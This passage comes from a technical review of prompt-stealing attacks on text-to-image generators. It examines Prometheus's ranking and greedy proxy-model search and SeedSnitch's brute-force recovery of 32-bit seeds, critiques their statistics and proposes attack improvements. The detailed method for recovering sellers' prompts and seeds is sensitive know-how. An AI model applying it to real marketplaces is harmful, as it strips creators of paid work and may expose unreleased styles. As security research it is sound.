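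Zhao and colleagues rejected an object detector as another source of details because it can identify a car but not its colour or the layout of the scene. This objection is fair for a detector used alone, but Mallick and colleagues combine one with a vision-language model. The model lists the visible objects, the detector locates each one, and the model then describes a full-resolution crop around it. They also work out counts and left-to-right order directly from the detector's boxes. Li and colleagues instead ask a vision-language model to insert two to six words about visible details into an existing caption, right after the words they modify.

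### How much of the original is on the list

Zhao and colleagues measured coverage, the share of the original prompts' modifiers that the candidate list contains. Static modifiers alone covered 77.8%. With dynamic modifiers added, coverage rose with the number of captions until it reached 95.8%. The marketplace prompts in their tests have about nine modifiers each, so the increase from 77.8% to 95.8% reduces the average number missing from about two per prompt to about 0.4.

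This is a large improvement, but coverage is easy to raise, because adding phrases to the list never lowers it. A list of every English phrase would score 100%. Coverage also depends on how strictly one matches phrases, such as whether "auditorium" counts as a match for "concert hall".

The search may also never try a phrase that is on the list. By default, Prometheus tests 200 candidates per target image, a fifth of them dynamic and the rest static. The 160 static tests would cover about 2% of a list as long as that of Shen and colleagues, which has 7,672 entries, and the ranking determines which phrases are tested.

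### Scoring a phrase in context

Zhao and colleagues call their ranking method contextual matching. With p for the base prompt (BLIP's caption), m for a modifier and I for the target image, the score is:

score(m) = cos(CLIP_text(p + m), CLIP_image(I)) − cos(CLIP_text(p), CLIP_image(I))

Here p + m is the caption with the modifier appended. The score is how much the modifier raises the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the target image. Computing it takes one pass through CLIP's text encoder per modifier and no image generation, so the attacker can score thousands of phrases with little compute.

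The subtracted term is the same for every modifier, so it has no effect on the order of the list for a given image. It only fixes the zero point, so that a positive score means the modifier improved the match. What affects the order is scoring the modifier together with the caption. The simpler alternative scores the modifier by itself:

cos(CLIP_text(m), CLIP_image(I))

Under this rule, "Mickey Mouse statue" should score very high on a picture of Mickey Mouse, even if the caption already names him. A phrase describing the lighting might score low by itself, even if it is what the caption lacks. Zhao and colleagues argue that a modifier is an addition to a prompt, so it should be judged by how much it adds.

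They attribute the simpler rule to CLIP Interrogator and blame it for the tool's irrelevant and repetitive phrases, but in one public version of the code, the tool uses that rule only in the first of two stages. It first scores phrases alone to pick the best medium, artist, art movement and popularity tag (such as "trending on Artstation"), and to cut its long general list to 2,048 phrases. It then scores whole prompts. It tries all 16 combinations of the four picks with the caption, and then, for up to 25 rounds, tries adding each remaining phrase to the current prompt and keeps the best one if the CLIP similarity rises.

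CLIP Interrogator also scores phrases in context, and is more thorough in that it rescores the remaining phrases after every addition, whereas contextual matching scores them all against the same base caption. If "auditorium" and "concert hall" would each improve the caption, contextual matching ranks both highly, even though the second adds little once the first is included. Neither method reliably prevents repetition. For the Mickey Mouse picture, CLIP Interrogator returned two versions of "Disney pixar 3d style", and Prometheus kept both "pack auditorium" and "auditorium". Prometheus's advantage over CLIP Interrogator comes from its dynamic modifiers and from testing candidates on a local proxy model.

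Mallick and colleagues use the same subtraction for a different purpose. Their method, PROVE, cuts a description into short claims and checks each one against a crop of the image. The baseline is the crop's CLIP similarity to the object's bare label, such as "car". PROVE keeps any claim that scores above this baseline or no more than a small margin below it, because CLIP similarity depends mostly on the noun that names the object, and a longer, more specific text can score lower even when every detail is correct.

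This is a problem for contextual matching too, since a correct modifier can have a negative score and rank too low to be tested. Phrases that describe position are especially at risk of this. Mallick and colleagues note that models like CLIP treat a text much like a bag of words for counting and spatial order, so PROVE does not use CLIP to check counts or spatial relations. CLIP can presumably give "with skyscrapers and streets below" a higher score for the skyscrapers and the streets, but it captures little of the meaning of "below".

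### What a correlation of 0.65 is worth

To check the ranking, Zhao and colleagues appended each modifier to the caption and measured the CLIP similarity between the resulting prompt and the target image. They also used CLIP's text encoder to measure how close that prompt was to the original. The correlation between the two measures was 0.65, compared with 0.37 when they scored the modifier alone.

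A correlation of 0.65 means that a straight line accounts for about 42% of the variance in prompt similarity, against 14% for a correlation of 0.37. If the score and prompt similarity both follow a normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two random candidates is the better one 73% of the time at a correlation of 0.65 and 62% of the time at 0.37, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is good enough to justify testing the list from the top down but, as Zhao and colleagues say, not to justify taking only the top twenty phrases. More than a quarter of such comparisons would still be wrong, and a correlation over the whole list may not hold among the few phrases at the top, where the choice matters most.

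The comparison between 0.65 and 0.37 probably also overstates the advantage of contextual matching. Its score and the measure of success both use the CLIP encoding of the same text, the caption plus the modifier, so some agreement is built in. The rule that scores a modifier alone uses a different text and lacks this built-in agreement. If the data points come from several images, differences in caption accuracy may add to the effect, because a more accurate caption tends to raise both quantities whichever modifier is appended. Subtracting the caption's own similarity, as the formula does, would remove part of this effect, but the correlation uses the similarity before subtraction. A fairer test would compute the correlation separately for each image and judge the prompts with a text encoder other than CLIP.

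### Removing the parts one at a time

Zhao and colleagues used ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method and run the rest, to measure how much the list and the ranking contribute to the final result. They first removed each kind of dynamic modifier. The scores are for 24 prompts from marketplaces, with the openly available model FLUX as the local proxy.

| Dynamic modifiers | CLIP similarity (images) | LPIPS | SBERT similarity |
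|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.882 | 0.674 | 0.796 |
| Position only | 0.891 | 0.665 | 0.807 |
| Subject detail only | 0.897 | 0.659 | 0.810 |
| Both | 0.901 | 0.653 | 0.814 |

Every measure improves with each addition, and subject detail helps more than position. But together they raise CLIP similarity by only 0.019. The two gains also overlap, since position adds 0.009 by itself but only 0.004 when subject detail is already included. Zhao and colleagues explain that subject detail already covers some of the position information, which is consistent with spaCy extracting both from the same captions. With 24 prompts and no measure of spread in the table, a difference of 0.004 is too small to rely on.

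Dynamic modifiers also account for less than half of Prometheus's lead over its rivals on image similarity. The best baseline in the same setting, GPT-4o's description, had a CLIP similarity of 0.848. Prometheus beats it by 0.034 without dynamic modifiers and by 0.053 with them.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced contextual matching with the simpler rule that scores each modifier alone, using the same prompts but three different proxy models. Each cell shows the score with the simpler rule first, then the score with contextual matching.

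| Proxy model | CLIP similarity (images) | LPIPS | SBERT similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.895 → 0.901 | 0.659 → 0.653 | 0.789 → 0.814 |
| ShuttleDiffusion | 0.902 → 0.912 | 0.655 → 0.644 | 0.796 → 0.798 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.893 → 0.901 | 0.642 → 0.625 | 0.793 → 0.799 |

All nine comparisons favour contextual matching, which makes a small real benefit likely, although the comparisons are not independent because they share the same prompts and the three measures tend to move together. SBERT similarity rose by 0.025 with FLUX, the result Zhao and colleagues single out, but by only 0.002 and 0.006 with the other two proxy models, so the FLUX result looks more like an outlier than a typical gain.

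The large difference between the two correlations thus leads to a difference of only about 0.01 or less in CLIP similarity. One likely reason is that the ranking only chooses which 200 phrases the search will test. A mediocre ranking can still include enough useful phrases, and the search then discards many of the bad ones.

The number of captions matters even less above 100. Zhao and colleagues varied it from 0 to 400 on the marketplace prompts and on a second set of prompts written for DALL·E. Results improved from 0 to 100 captions, then stayed about level. They conclude that the extracted phrases are good enough for a few captions to suffice. Another possible explanation is that the budget allows only about 40 dynamic modifiers to be tested, so once the captions have supplied 40 reasonable ones, further captions can raise the coverage of the list without much effect on the recovered prompt.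 Either way, an attacker could cut the default of 400 captions to 100 with little effect on the results.

### Phrases that nobody proposed

Mallick and colleagues use the term "recall ceiling" for the limit that a candidate list sets on every later step. In PROVE, an object missing from the list of nouns given to the detector gets no box, crop or description, so it can never appear in the prompt. Prometheus has the same kind of ceiling. If Black Panther is in neither the 400 captions nor the static list, a better ranking or a larger query budget will not put him in the prompt. The search may find a substitute, as it did with "auditorium" for "concert hall", but a proper name often has no good substitute.

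Another limit is that Prometheus only appends phrases to the base caption, so mistakes in the caption stay in the recovered prompt. In the Black Panther example, the final prompt has the right hero, city and time of day, but it still describes him as flying, whereas in the original he leaps from roof to roof.

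## Greedy search guided by generated images

After the ranking step, the attacker has a caption of the target image and two sorted lists of phrases, one dynamic and one static. Prometheus then tries the phrases one at a time on a local proxy model and uses the resulting images to decide which to keep. Simply appending the top phrases would be quicker, but Zhao and colleagues advise against it because the ranking comes from CLIP, which responds to language differently from the generator. A phrase that CLIP ranks highly may hardly change the picture, or may spoil it. A fixed cut-off also suits some images badly, since a plain picture may need three extra phrases and an ornate one fifteen.

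### The loop

1. Generate an image from the base prompt, which at the start is just the caption, and measure how close it comes to the target image.
2. Append the next phrase on the list to the base prompt.
3. Generate an image from the longer prompt.
4. Compute the fidelity gain, which is how much closer the new image is to the target than the old one.
5. If the gain exceeds 0.005, make the longer prompt the new base prompt and its image the one to beat. Otherwise discard the phrase.
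6. Go back to step 2 until the query budget of 200 runs out. The base prompt at that point is the recovered prompt.

The search tests the dynamic phrases before the static ones because Zhao and colleagues regard them as completing the subject. They split the budget 1:4 between the two lists, giving 40 dynamic and 160 static tests. A full run generates 201 images, including the one from the bare caption. In their written description, the search can also stop early once the match is good enough, but the pseudocode doesn't include this step.

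A greedy search takes the best immediate improvement and never reconsiders it. Zhao and colleagues say their search looks for the phrases with the largest gain, but their pseudocode goes through the list in order and accepts any phrase that clears the threshold. To find the largest gain, the search would have to test every remaining phrase before each addition, so adding five phrases from a list of 200 would require generating almost 1,000 images. This approach is practical for CLIP Interrogator because it generates no images.

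Updating the image to beat in step 5 is essential. If the search kept comparing new images with the one from the original caption, it would accept almost every phrase it tried after the first strong one, because every later prompt would contain that strong phrase and benefit from it. A comment in the pseudocode confirms that the search updates both the base prompt and the best score.

### The fidelity gain

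Write I for the target image, I_old for the image from the current base prompt and I_new for the image from the prompt with modifier m added. The gain is the improvement in CLIP similarity plus the improvement in LPIPS:

Δ(m) = [CLIP(I_new, I) − CLIP(I_old, I)] + [LPIPS(I_old, I) − LPIPS(I_new, I)]

The second bracket subtracts the new image's value from the old one's because LPIPS is a distance, so a lower number is better. Zhao and colleagues' equation subtracts old from new in both brackets, as if LPIPS were a similarity, which would raise a phrase's score for making the image look less like the target. Their code presumably reverses the sign, since Prometheus ends up with lower LPIPS distances than every method they compare it with, but anyone rebuilding the attack from the equation has to correct the sign. The paper also attaches the 0.005 threshold to the ranking formula, which is evidently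 a mistake.

Zhao and colleagues use two terms because they worry about overfitting to appearance. Every generated image contains details that are not in its prompt, such as a lamp in the background or a figure's turned head. A search that rewarded only visual likeness would add phrases for these details, and the recovered prompt would contain modifiers that the original lacked. CLIP similarity responds mostly to what a picture is about, so it should give less credit for matching such details. But it is too coarse to use alone, because two pictures of the same subject can score high and still look quite different.

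The two terms have equal weight, which is reasonable if they tend to change by similar amounts. On the marketplace prompts, with FLUX as the proxy, plain BLIP captions had a CLIP similarity of 0.768 and an LPIPS distance of 0.757. Prometheus raised the similarity to 0.901 and lowered the distance to 0.653, improvements of 0.133 and 0.104. The combined improvement, about 0.24, is nearly fifty times the threshold for accepting a phrase.

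The combined score still depends partly on chance. LPIPS compares two images position by position, so it gives a large distance if the same figures stand in different places. The LPIPS term therefore changes with the random noise from which generation starts, and it is added to the sum without being scaled down. Including CLIP similarity only gives a relevant phrase a better chance of outweighing this variation. Zhao and colleagues do not report a search with either term alone, with different weights or with another threshold, so there is no evidence on whether this combination is a good one.

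### Two phrases for two Mickey Mice

The Mickey Mouse picture from the previous section shows how the rule works. Its original prompt set the scene in a concert hall, and Prometheus started from the caption "Two Mickey Mice are talking on stage". Prometheus did add the phrase "orchestra", but the phrase "red curtain" and the scores below are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | CLIP similarity | LPIPS | Gain | Decision |
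|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 0.820 | 0.700 | | Starting point |
| Caption, orchestra | 0.851 | 0.684 | +0.047 | Keep "orchestra" |
| Caption, orchestra, red curtain | 0.858 | 0.702 | −0.011 | Discard "red curtain" |

"Orchestra" raises CLIP similarity by 0.031 and lowers the LPIPS distance by 0.016. The total gain is 0.031 + 0.016 = 0.047, well above the 0.005 threshold, so the search keeps the phrase and uses its image as the new baseline.

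Adding "red curtain" raises CLIP similarity by another 0.007, perhaps because curtains go with stages. But the curtain covers part of the hall and increases the LPIPS distance by 0.018. The gain is 0.007 − 0.018 = −0.011, so the search drops the phrase. The search would have kept it if it used CLIP similarity alone, or if it used the equation as printed, which gives a gain of 0.007 + 0.018 = 0.025.

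The search always compares a new image with the latest accepted one. If it compared against the bare caption instead, the prompt with both phrases would show a gain of 0.036, all of it due to "orchestra".

### How many phrases pass by luck

In the example, every change in the score comes from the phrase. In practice, an image also depends on random noise, so a useless phrase can pass because its image happens to come out closer to the target. Zhao and colleagues do not estimate how often this happens, but a simple model gives a rough idea.

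Suppose that all 200 phrases are useless and the threshold is zero. Each image then gets a random score, independent of the others and from the same distribution, with no ties. A phrase passes only if its image beats the best one so far, which means that it must be the best of all the images up to that point, including the one from the bare caption. The second image has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1 in 3 chance, and the last has a 1 in 201 chance. The expected number of useless phrases in the final prompt is therefore:

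1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/201 = H₂₀₁ − 1 ≈ 5.88 − 1 = 4.88

Here H₂₀₁ is the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/201. The search accepts an average of 4.9 useless phrases, with a standard deviation of about two, and the chance that it accepts none is 1 in 201. It accepts most of them early, while the score to beat is still low. The 40 dynamic tests account for 3.3 of the 4.9, and the 160 static tests for the other 1.6.

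Prometheus also added five phrases to the caption of the Mickey Mouse picture. The ranking had already put phrases related to the picture at the top of both lists, so even phrases picked by chance would probably look relevant. The number and plausibility of the additions are therefore not evidence that the feedback worked, though they don't show that Prometheus chose the phrases at random either.

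"Auditorium" looks the most doubtful of the five. The algorithm appends phrases in the order it accepts them, so it had already added "pack auditorium" when it accepted "auditorium". Repeating a word can strengthen its effect on an image, but luck would explain the result just as well.

The estimate depends on each of the model's assumptions. The real threshold of 0.005 reduces the number of phrases that pass by luck, but how much depends on the random variation in scores, which Zhao and colleagues do not report. The threshold makes little difference if scores typically vary by 0.05 from one image to the next, but almost no phrases pass by luck if they vary by 0.001.

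Phrases that really help also increase the number of useless phrases the search accepts. A helpful phrase improves all later images, so after a large real gain, the score to beat comes from a single image of the new, better kind. The next useless phrase again has nearly a 1 in 2 chance of beating it, as if the search had partly started over.

The seed probably matters most. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether they keep it fixed during a run, but the code they promise to publish would show this. If the seed changes for every image, it is reasonable to assume that the scores are independent. Fixing the seed removes a large source of random variation, but a useless phrase still changes the text vectors, which changes the image slightly and can raise or lower the score.

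A fixed seed also makes each new image a variation on the last accepted one, so a lucky gain can carry over to the next test. In the extreme case, a useless phrase would be as likely to raise the score as to lower it, whatever the current score, and half of the 200 phrases would pass at a zero threshold. The Mickey Mouse prompt has only five additions, so it is far from that extreme.

The search also rejects good phrases by chance. Suppose that the seed changes each time, that the random variation in scores is normally distributed, and that a phrase raises the expected score by one standard deviation. Its image then scores higher than a single earlier image 76% of the time. After 100 useless phrases, it scores higher than the best of the 101 earlier images only about 8% of the time. A good phrase is therefore less likely to be accepted if it comes late in the list.

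The standard remedy is to generate several images from each prompt and compare the averages. Averaging over four seeds halves the random variation but takes four times as many images, so 200 images would cover only about 50 phrases.

### What the feedback adds

Zhao and colleagues tested the value of feedback by replacing the greedy search with two methods that generate no trial images. Direct splicing appends the 20 highest-ranked modifiers to the caption. Random sampling appends 20 modifiers drawn at random from the 200 highest-ranked, a pool the same size as the query budget.

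All the methods did fairly well. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the ranking, since every phrase in the pool had already scored well on CLIP. The greedy search did better than the others on both image and prompt similarity, by what they call a significant margin. They chart the results without giving the values, so it is hard to compare the size of this advantage with the results of the other ablations.

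The comparison supports using feedback, but it may exaggerate the benefit. Both alternatives add 20 phrases, roughly twice the nine or so modifiers in a typical marketplace prompt. The greedy search can stop adding phrases when they no longer help, and it kept only five for the Mickey Mouse picture, so some of its advantage may come from shorter prompts. Adding only the top five or nine phrases would have been a fairer comparison, because extra phrases make the prompt less similar to the original as well as changing the picture.

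The image scores also favour the greedy search because it chooses phrases by CLIP similarity and LPIPS, the same two measures Zhao and colleagues use to grade the result. An improvement in SBERT similarity is more persuasive, since the search has no access to the original prompt and cannot optimise for that score. But SBERT similarity measures only meaning, and *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, a critique from 2026, objects to evaluations that rely only on semantic similarity. It proposes measures of how well an attack reproduces the style and recovers the modifiers that matter. The feedback ablation does not test either of these separately.

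A useful further control would be to build 200 prompts from random selections of the ranked phrases, generate an image from each, and keep the prompt whose image is closest to the target. It would use the same number of trial images as the greedy search, but no prompt would build on an earlier success. If it did nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from having many images to choose from rather than from the greedy procedure.

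### A hundred queries and two minutes

Zhao and colleagues also varied the query budget from 50 to 300 on both the marketplace prompts and the prompts written for DALL·E. Image and prompt similarity improved clearly between 50 and 100 queries and then levelled off. At a ratio of 1:4, a budget of 100 covers 20 dynamic and 80 static phrases, half the default number of each.

They take the levelling-off as a sign that the ranking works, because the useful phrases seem to be near the top of the lists. That is plausible, but the rising score to beat would produce a similar curve. Even if the list is in random order, a good phrase has a much smaller chance of passing after 100 tests than at the start, as the calculation above shows. Repeating the experiment with a shuffled list would distinguish between the two explanations, because the search should then take longer to level off if the ranking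 is responsible.

Zhao and colleagues recovered each prompt in about two minutes on average, using a single RTX A6000 workstation graphics card. That time includes captioning and ranking, so generating each of the 201 images takes at most about 0.6 seconds on average. It helps that the proxies include fast versions of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which need only a few denoising steps. By comparison, Mächtle and colleagues' tool takes 140 minutes to find a seed by brute force before it starts searching for the prompt.

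Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call running time the main limitation of Prometheus, since PromptStealer and plain captioning process the image only once. They consider it acceptable because the images worth attacking are curated works, which are few compared with all the images on the web. At two minutes each, one graphics card could work through 720 prompts a day. They also point out that halving the default budget to 100 queries would save up to a minute per prompt with little loss.

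An attacker could also use the spare 100 images to check the result. A prompt with five added phrases has five shorter versions that each leave out one phrase. Generating all six prompts on the same sixteen seeds takes 96 images and gives sixteen comparisons for each phrase, enough to identify many that were accepted by chance. Prometheus has no such step and keeps every phrase it accepts.

### Order, and phrases that work in pairs

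Because accepted phrases are never removed, the result depends on the order of the list. Suppose "statue" and "sculpture" would each bring the Mickey Mouse image closer to the target, with "sculpture" doing slightly more. If "statue" comes first, the search accepts it. "Sculpture" then has to improve on an image that already shows a statue, and if it doesn't, the recovered prompt keeps the weaker word.

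The order of the two lists also matters. Prometheus chooses scene details before it tests any static style phrases, so it may evaluate those details on images in the wrong style. If the target is a photograph of a sculpture and the proxy draws a cartoon from the bare caption, the search tests "orchestra" by whether it improves the cartoon. Testing style first would instead mean evaluating style phrases on images that lack much of the target's content. Zhao and colleagues give a reason for their order but do not compare it with the reverse.

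A greedy search can also miss phrases that help only together. For example, the target might be a portrait in which a forest fills the silhouette of a face, made with the phrases "double exposure" and "pine forest". Adding only "pine forest" may put the person in front of some trees, and adding only "double exposure" may blend the face with a city or a second face. If each phrase lowers the score on its own, the search rejects both and never tries them together. The threshold causes a milder version of this problem. Two phrases that each raise the score by 0.004 both fail, although together they would raise it by about 0.008.

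Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that modifiers may depend on each other. But they argue that testing combinations would add little, because every candidate has already passed the ranking and so describes the target reasonably well by itself. A list of 200 phrases contains 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs, so testing every pair would take about 100 times as long as testing every phrase. They consider this unacceptable for such a limited gain.

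One result from their ablations supports them. The gains from subject detail and from position phrases overlapped instead of reinforcing each other. But an average over 24 prompts can hide a few pictures for which a particular combination matters a lot.

The argument from the ranking is weaker. Contextual matching tests each phrase with only the caption, so a phrase that helps only in combination with another will tend to score badly and may be excluded from the 200 before the search starts. That doesn't show the phrase was useless. Even when two phrases each score well, their scores don't show what they would do together.

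Zhao and colleagues argued that the gain from pairs would be small but did not measure it. At 0.6 seconds per image, testing 19,900 pairs takes about 3.3 hours for each prompt, so all 24 marketplace prompts would take about 80 hours on one graphics card. That is too slow for routine attacks on prompts that mostly sell for a few dollars, but it is a modest experiment for a research group.

An attacker can also go beyond single phrases without testing all 19,900 pairs. The 20 highest-ranked phrases form only 190 pairs, fewer than the default number of queries. Another option is beam search, which carries forward several promising prompts instead of a single base prompt. With three prompts, it would take about three times as long, or six minutes per target image, but a phrase that fails to improve one prompt could still improve another. Genetic algorithms, such as the one that Mächtle and colleagues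 use, also keep a group of prompts and can combine phrases from different prompts.

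## The local proxy model and the unknown seed

Prometheus evaluates every phrase using an image from a different model than the one that made the target image. The seller may have used Midjourney or DALL·E, while the trial images come from FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5. The trial images also start from noise unrelated to the noise used for the target image.

### Why a prompt carries over

Developers train text-to-image models on huge collections of captioned pictures, and the captions use much the same words for the same things. A model that has learned "concert hall" will draw a stage and rows of seats, whoever trained it. The proxy's picture only has to change in the right direction when the search adds a phrase, even if it doesn't match the victim model's picture, because the greedy search uses the gain in score rather than the absolute score.

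*Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives some evidence for this from a related task. Its method rewrites users' prompts so that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces images with a higher automatic score. The same prompts also beat those of rival methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SSD-1B, SDXL-Turbo and Stable Diffusion 3. But all five models belong to the Stable Diffusion family, and a high score does not mean that an image resembles a particular picture.

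Li and colleagues tested the transfer more directly. They took 50 images from DiffusionDB, treated the generator as unknown, and used a proxy to guide the recovery. They describe the recovery as reliable, but DiffusionDB consists of Stable Diffusion images, so the model's family was known and only its version was unknown.

### Where the two models differ

The victim model's training data may include a character or an illustrator that the proxy's training data lacks. Adding the correct name then changes nothing in the proxy's image, so the gain stays below the threshold and the search rejects the name. It may accept "thick outlines" and "flat colours" instead. Such a prompt can work quite well, but it no longer resembles the seller's text.

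A commercial service may also rewrite the prompt before its image model receives it. In the best-known case, DALL·E 3, a language model adds detail to the user's text. The target image then shows details the seller never typed, and a perfect search would recover the rewritten prompt. If the attacker enters that prompt into DALL·E 3, the service rewrites it again. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss this, although some of their market images came from DALL·E.

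They do raise a related case, in which an artist supplies their own earlier drafts along with a prompt asking for a portrait in the style of those drafts. They consider this a privacy risk, since the stolen prompt could expose an unreleased style. It also limits the attack, because a proxy given only the text cannot draw the style, so the search can at best find a description of it.

Default settings cause a subtler mismatch. One of them is the guidance scale, which Huang, Amgain and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prompt Stealing Attacks against Synthetic Video*, explain as part of their work on stealing prompts from generated videos. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt p and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler combines the two:

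ε̃ = ε̂(∅) + w · (ε̂(p) − ε̂(∅))

At w = 1 this is the ordinary estimate, and a larger w exaggerates the prompt's effect. Hosted services choose such settings for their users, and Midjourney also adds a recognisable look. If that look is more saturated than the proxy's, adding "vivid colours" to the prompt will bring the proxy's image closer to the target even if the seller never typed the phrase. On Midjourney, the phrase will then make the colours too saturated.

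### Three proxies and 24 market images

The marketplace set used by Zhao and colleagues has eight themes with three images each. Stable Diffusion generated the images for three themes, Leonardo.ai and DALL·E for two each, and Midjourney for one. Midjourney, the service most often named as a victim in this literature, therefore accounts for three of the 24 images.

They ran the attack on this set with each of three proxies. The attack success rate is the share of recovered prompts whose SBERT similarity to the original exceeds 0.8.

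| Proxy | CLIP similarity (images) | SBERT similarity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.901 | 0.814 | 58.3% |
| ShuttleDiffusion | 0.912 | 0.798 | 54.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.901 | 0.799 | 62.5% |

The success rates look further apart than they are. They correspond to 14, 13 and 15 prompts out of 24.

The plain BLIP captions in the same experiment help in judging such differences. BLIP uses no proxy and the 24 pictures are the same each time, so its text scores should be equal in all three columns. But its SBERT similarity was 0.724, 0.672 and 0.710, and its success rate was 14.6%, 8.3% and 16.7%. Variation between runs can evidently move the success rate by eight points, as much as the whole spread between the proxies. The results therefore give no reason to prefer one proxy, and they suggest that the choice among good recent models matters little, which helps an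 attacker.

Zhao and colleagues do not say which model generated the images they scored, but it was probably the proxy. If so, a CLIP similarity of 0.9 means the recovered prompt works on the proxy, and only the SBERT score relates to what the seller typed into the victim model. This may not matter to someone who wants more pictures in the same style from a free local model, but someone who wants to use or resell the prompt on Midjourney would want to see it run there.

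### A test set that the proxies drew themselves

Zhao and colleagues call the second test set DALLEPrompt, which is misleading. Its prompts were written for DALL·E, but the three proxy models (FLUX, ShuttleDiffusion and Stable Diffusion 3.5) generated the images, 50 each.

Zhao and colleagues never state outright that each proxy attacked its own images, but this is the natural reading because there are three sets of images and one column of results per proxy. If so, the test removes the difference between proxy and victim that the attack has to overcome in practice. Mallick and colleagues criticize Li and colleagues' attack for this, since its main tests use one generator for both the target and the reconstruction. They warn that a method tested this way can overfit to a single generator.

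Most scores were lower on this set, though one would expect them to be higher. CLIP similarity fell with all three proxies, to 0.873 for FLUX, 0.890 for ShuttleDiffusion and 0.897 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The success rate fell to 48.3% with FLUX and 52.7% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, but rose slightly to 56.0% with ShuttleDiffusion. Zhao and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap between the sets. First, commercial models follow instructions more closely, so their images show more of what the prompt describes. Second, prompts that people sell are more specific and distinctive than the public ones in DALLEPrompt, which could be worded in many ways.

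Both reasons are plausible, but the two sets differ in both prompts and generators, so the comparison cannot show how much a mismatched proxy hurts the results. A cleaner experiment would use Stable Diffusion 3.5 as the proxy for attacking FLUX's images, and do the same for the other five mismatched pairs. That makes 300 prompts, or about ten hours on one graphics card at the reported two minutes each.

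### What the wrong noise does to the feedback

Even a proxy identical to the victim model would leave the seed unknown. In the experiment by Mächtle and colleagues described at the start, the original prompt, run on the same model with a new seed, had a median CLIP similarity of only about 0.81 to the reference image and an LPIPS distance of about 0.7.

Prometheus reached about 0.90 and 0.64 on the market images. The two experiments used different pictures and perhaps different versions of CLIP, so these scores don't show that the stolen prompts beat the originals. But the search may already be near the score that the true prompt would reach, and above that level a higher score can mean only a closer fit to incidental details of one picture. Zhao and colleagues had the original prompts and could have measured that level by rendering them on each proxy.

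Mächtle and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that search with generated images cannot work effectively without the seed, because the seed changes an image more than a phrase does and the distance to the target therefore mostly measures the seed. This doesn't quite follow, because a search compares two trial images by their distances to the target. If both images start from the same wrong noise, much of the error due to that noise is present in both distances and cancels. The sensitivity of LPIPS to position remains. If the search changes its seed between trials, the errors no longer cancel in this way, and the chance acceptances discussed in the previous section become more common.

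They also asked whether a rough approximation of the noise would do. They moved the starting noise step by step away from the original and found that the seed began to outweigh a changed phrase at a mean squared error of about 0.1. For two noise grids with mean 0 and variance 1, this error depends only on their correlation ρ:

mean squared error = 2 − 2ρ

Unrelated noise therefore gives an error of 2, and an error of 0.1 requires a correlation of 0.95. The paper's best approximation, from 500 steps of gradient optimisation, had an error of 1.00. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, but a grid of zeros would also have an error of 1.00, so it is hard to tell how much of the noise the optimisation had found.

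### Finding the seed without drawing anything

Because approximation failed, Mächtle and colleagues search for the exact seed. Their tool, SeedSnitch, encodes the target image into its latent grid z₀ and expands each candidate seed s into noise ε_s. It then computes the mean squared error between z₀ and each ε_s, and selects the seed with the lowest error. It doesn't need the prompt or the denoising network.

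It may seem odd that a finished picture should resemble the static it came from. Writing out the error shows how little resemblance is necessary:

MSE(z₀, ε_s) = mean(z₀²) + mean(ε_s²) − 2 · mean(z₀ · ε_s)

The first term is the same for every seed and the second is always close to 1, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the last term, the overlap between the picture and the noise. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 65,536 latent numbers. The correlation between a wrong seed's noise and the picture is therefore random, with a standard deviation of 1/√65,536, or about 0.004. Among 100,000 wrong seeds, the highest correlation would be about 0.017. The true seed ranks first if the picture's correlation with its noise is still somewhat higher than that after denoising.

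Mächtle and colleagues generated 1,000 images with random seeds between 0 and 100,000, the range that the reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses. SeedSnitch tried all 100,000 seeds on each image and identified the right one every time, in about 85 seconds per image.

Most software accepts seeds longer than 32 bits, but PyTorch, the library these tools run on, uses only the lowest 32 bits when it generates noise on the CPU. Two seeds that differ by a multiple of 2³² therefore give identical noise, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities. Mächtle and colleagues found this weakness in ComfyUI, InvokeAI, the macOS version of AUTOMATIC1111 and some configurations of Hugging Face's Diffusers library.

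To search the whole range, SeedSnitch first compares only 8,192 of the latent numbers, then rechecks the best candidates with 32,768. This took 140 minutes per image on two server processors, a rate of about half a million seeds per second. Generating an image for every seed would take about 80 years at Prometheus's speed of 0.6 seconds per image.

### Seeds on a public gallery

Mächtle and colleagues then collected 895 Stable Diffusion 3.5 images from CivitAI, a site where users often publish the seed with the image. They hid each true seed among 100,000 random ones, and SeedSnitch identified the true seed for 95% of the images. They guess that people had edited the remaining images or used another noise generator.

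The paper's headline claim, that an attacker can brute-force about 95% of these seeds in 140 minutes each, combines results from two experiments. The 95% comes from the test with 100,000 decoys. The full search over 4.3 billion seeds covered only 50 images, which the team chose because they already knew that the noise came from the main processor. It succeeded on all 50, using the compressed JPG files that any visitor can download. Nobody ran the full search on the whole collection, but the claim is a reasonable extrapolation because 95% of the published seeds fall within the 32-bit range.

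The seeds cluster between 2²⁹ and 2³², as they would if chosen uniformly at random, because seven eighths of all 32-bit numbers lie in that interval. Mächtle and colleagues also treat this cluster as a security problem. The 32-bit range is too small, but the cluster doesn't show that users chose badly within it. A second, smaller cluster below 512 does look like numbers people typed in by hand.

### PromptPirate

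With the seed in hand, Mächtle and colleagues search for the modifiers. Their method, PromptPirate, takes the subject from a captioning model and uses a genetic algorithm for the rest:

1. Create 150 candidates, each a random set of 3 to 12 modifiers that appear in at least 1% of the training prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection.
2. Generate an image from each candidate with the recovered seed, and measure the mean squared error between its latent grid and the target's.
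3. Select parents through small tournaments in which the candidate with the lowest error wins.
4. Cut two parents at random points and join the start of one list to the end of the other.
5. Occasionally replace, insert or delete a modifier.
6. Copy the best 5% unchanged into the next generation, and repeat for 25 generations.

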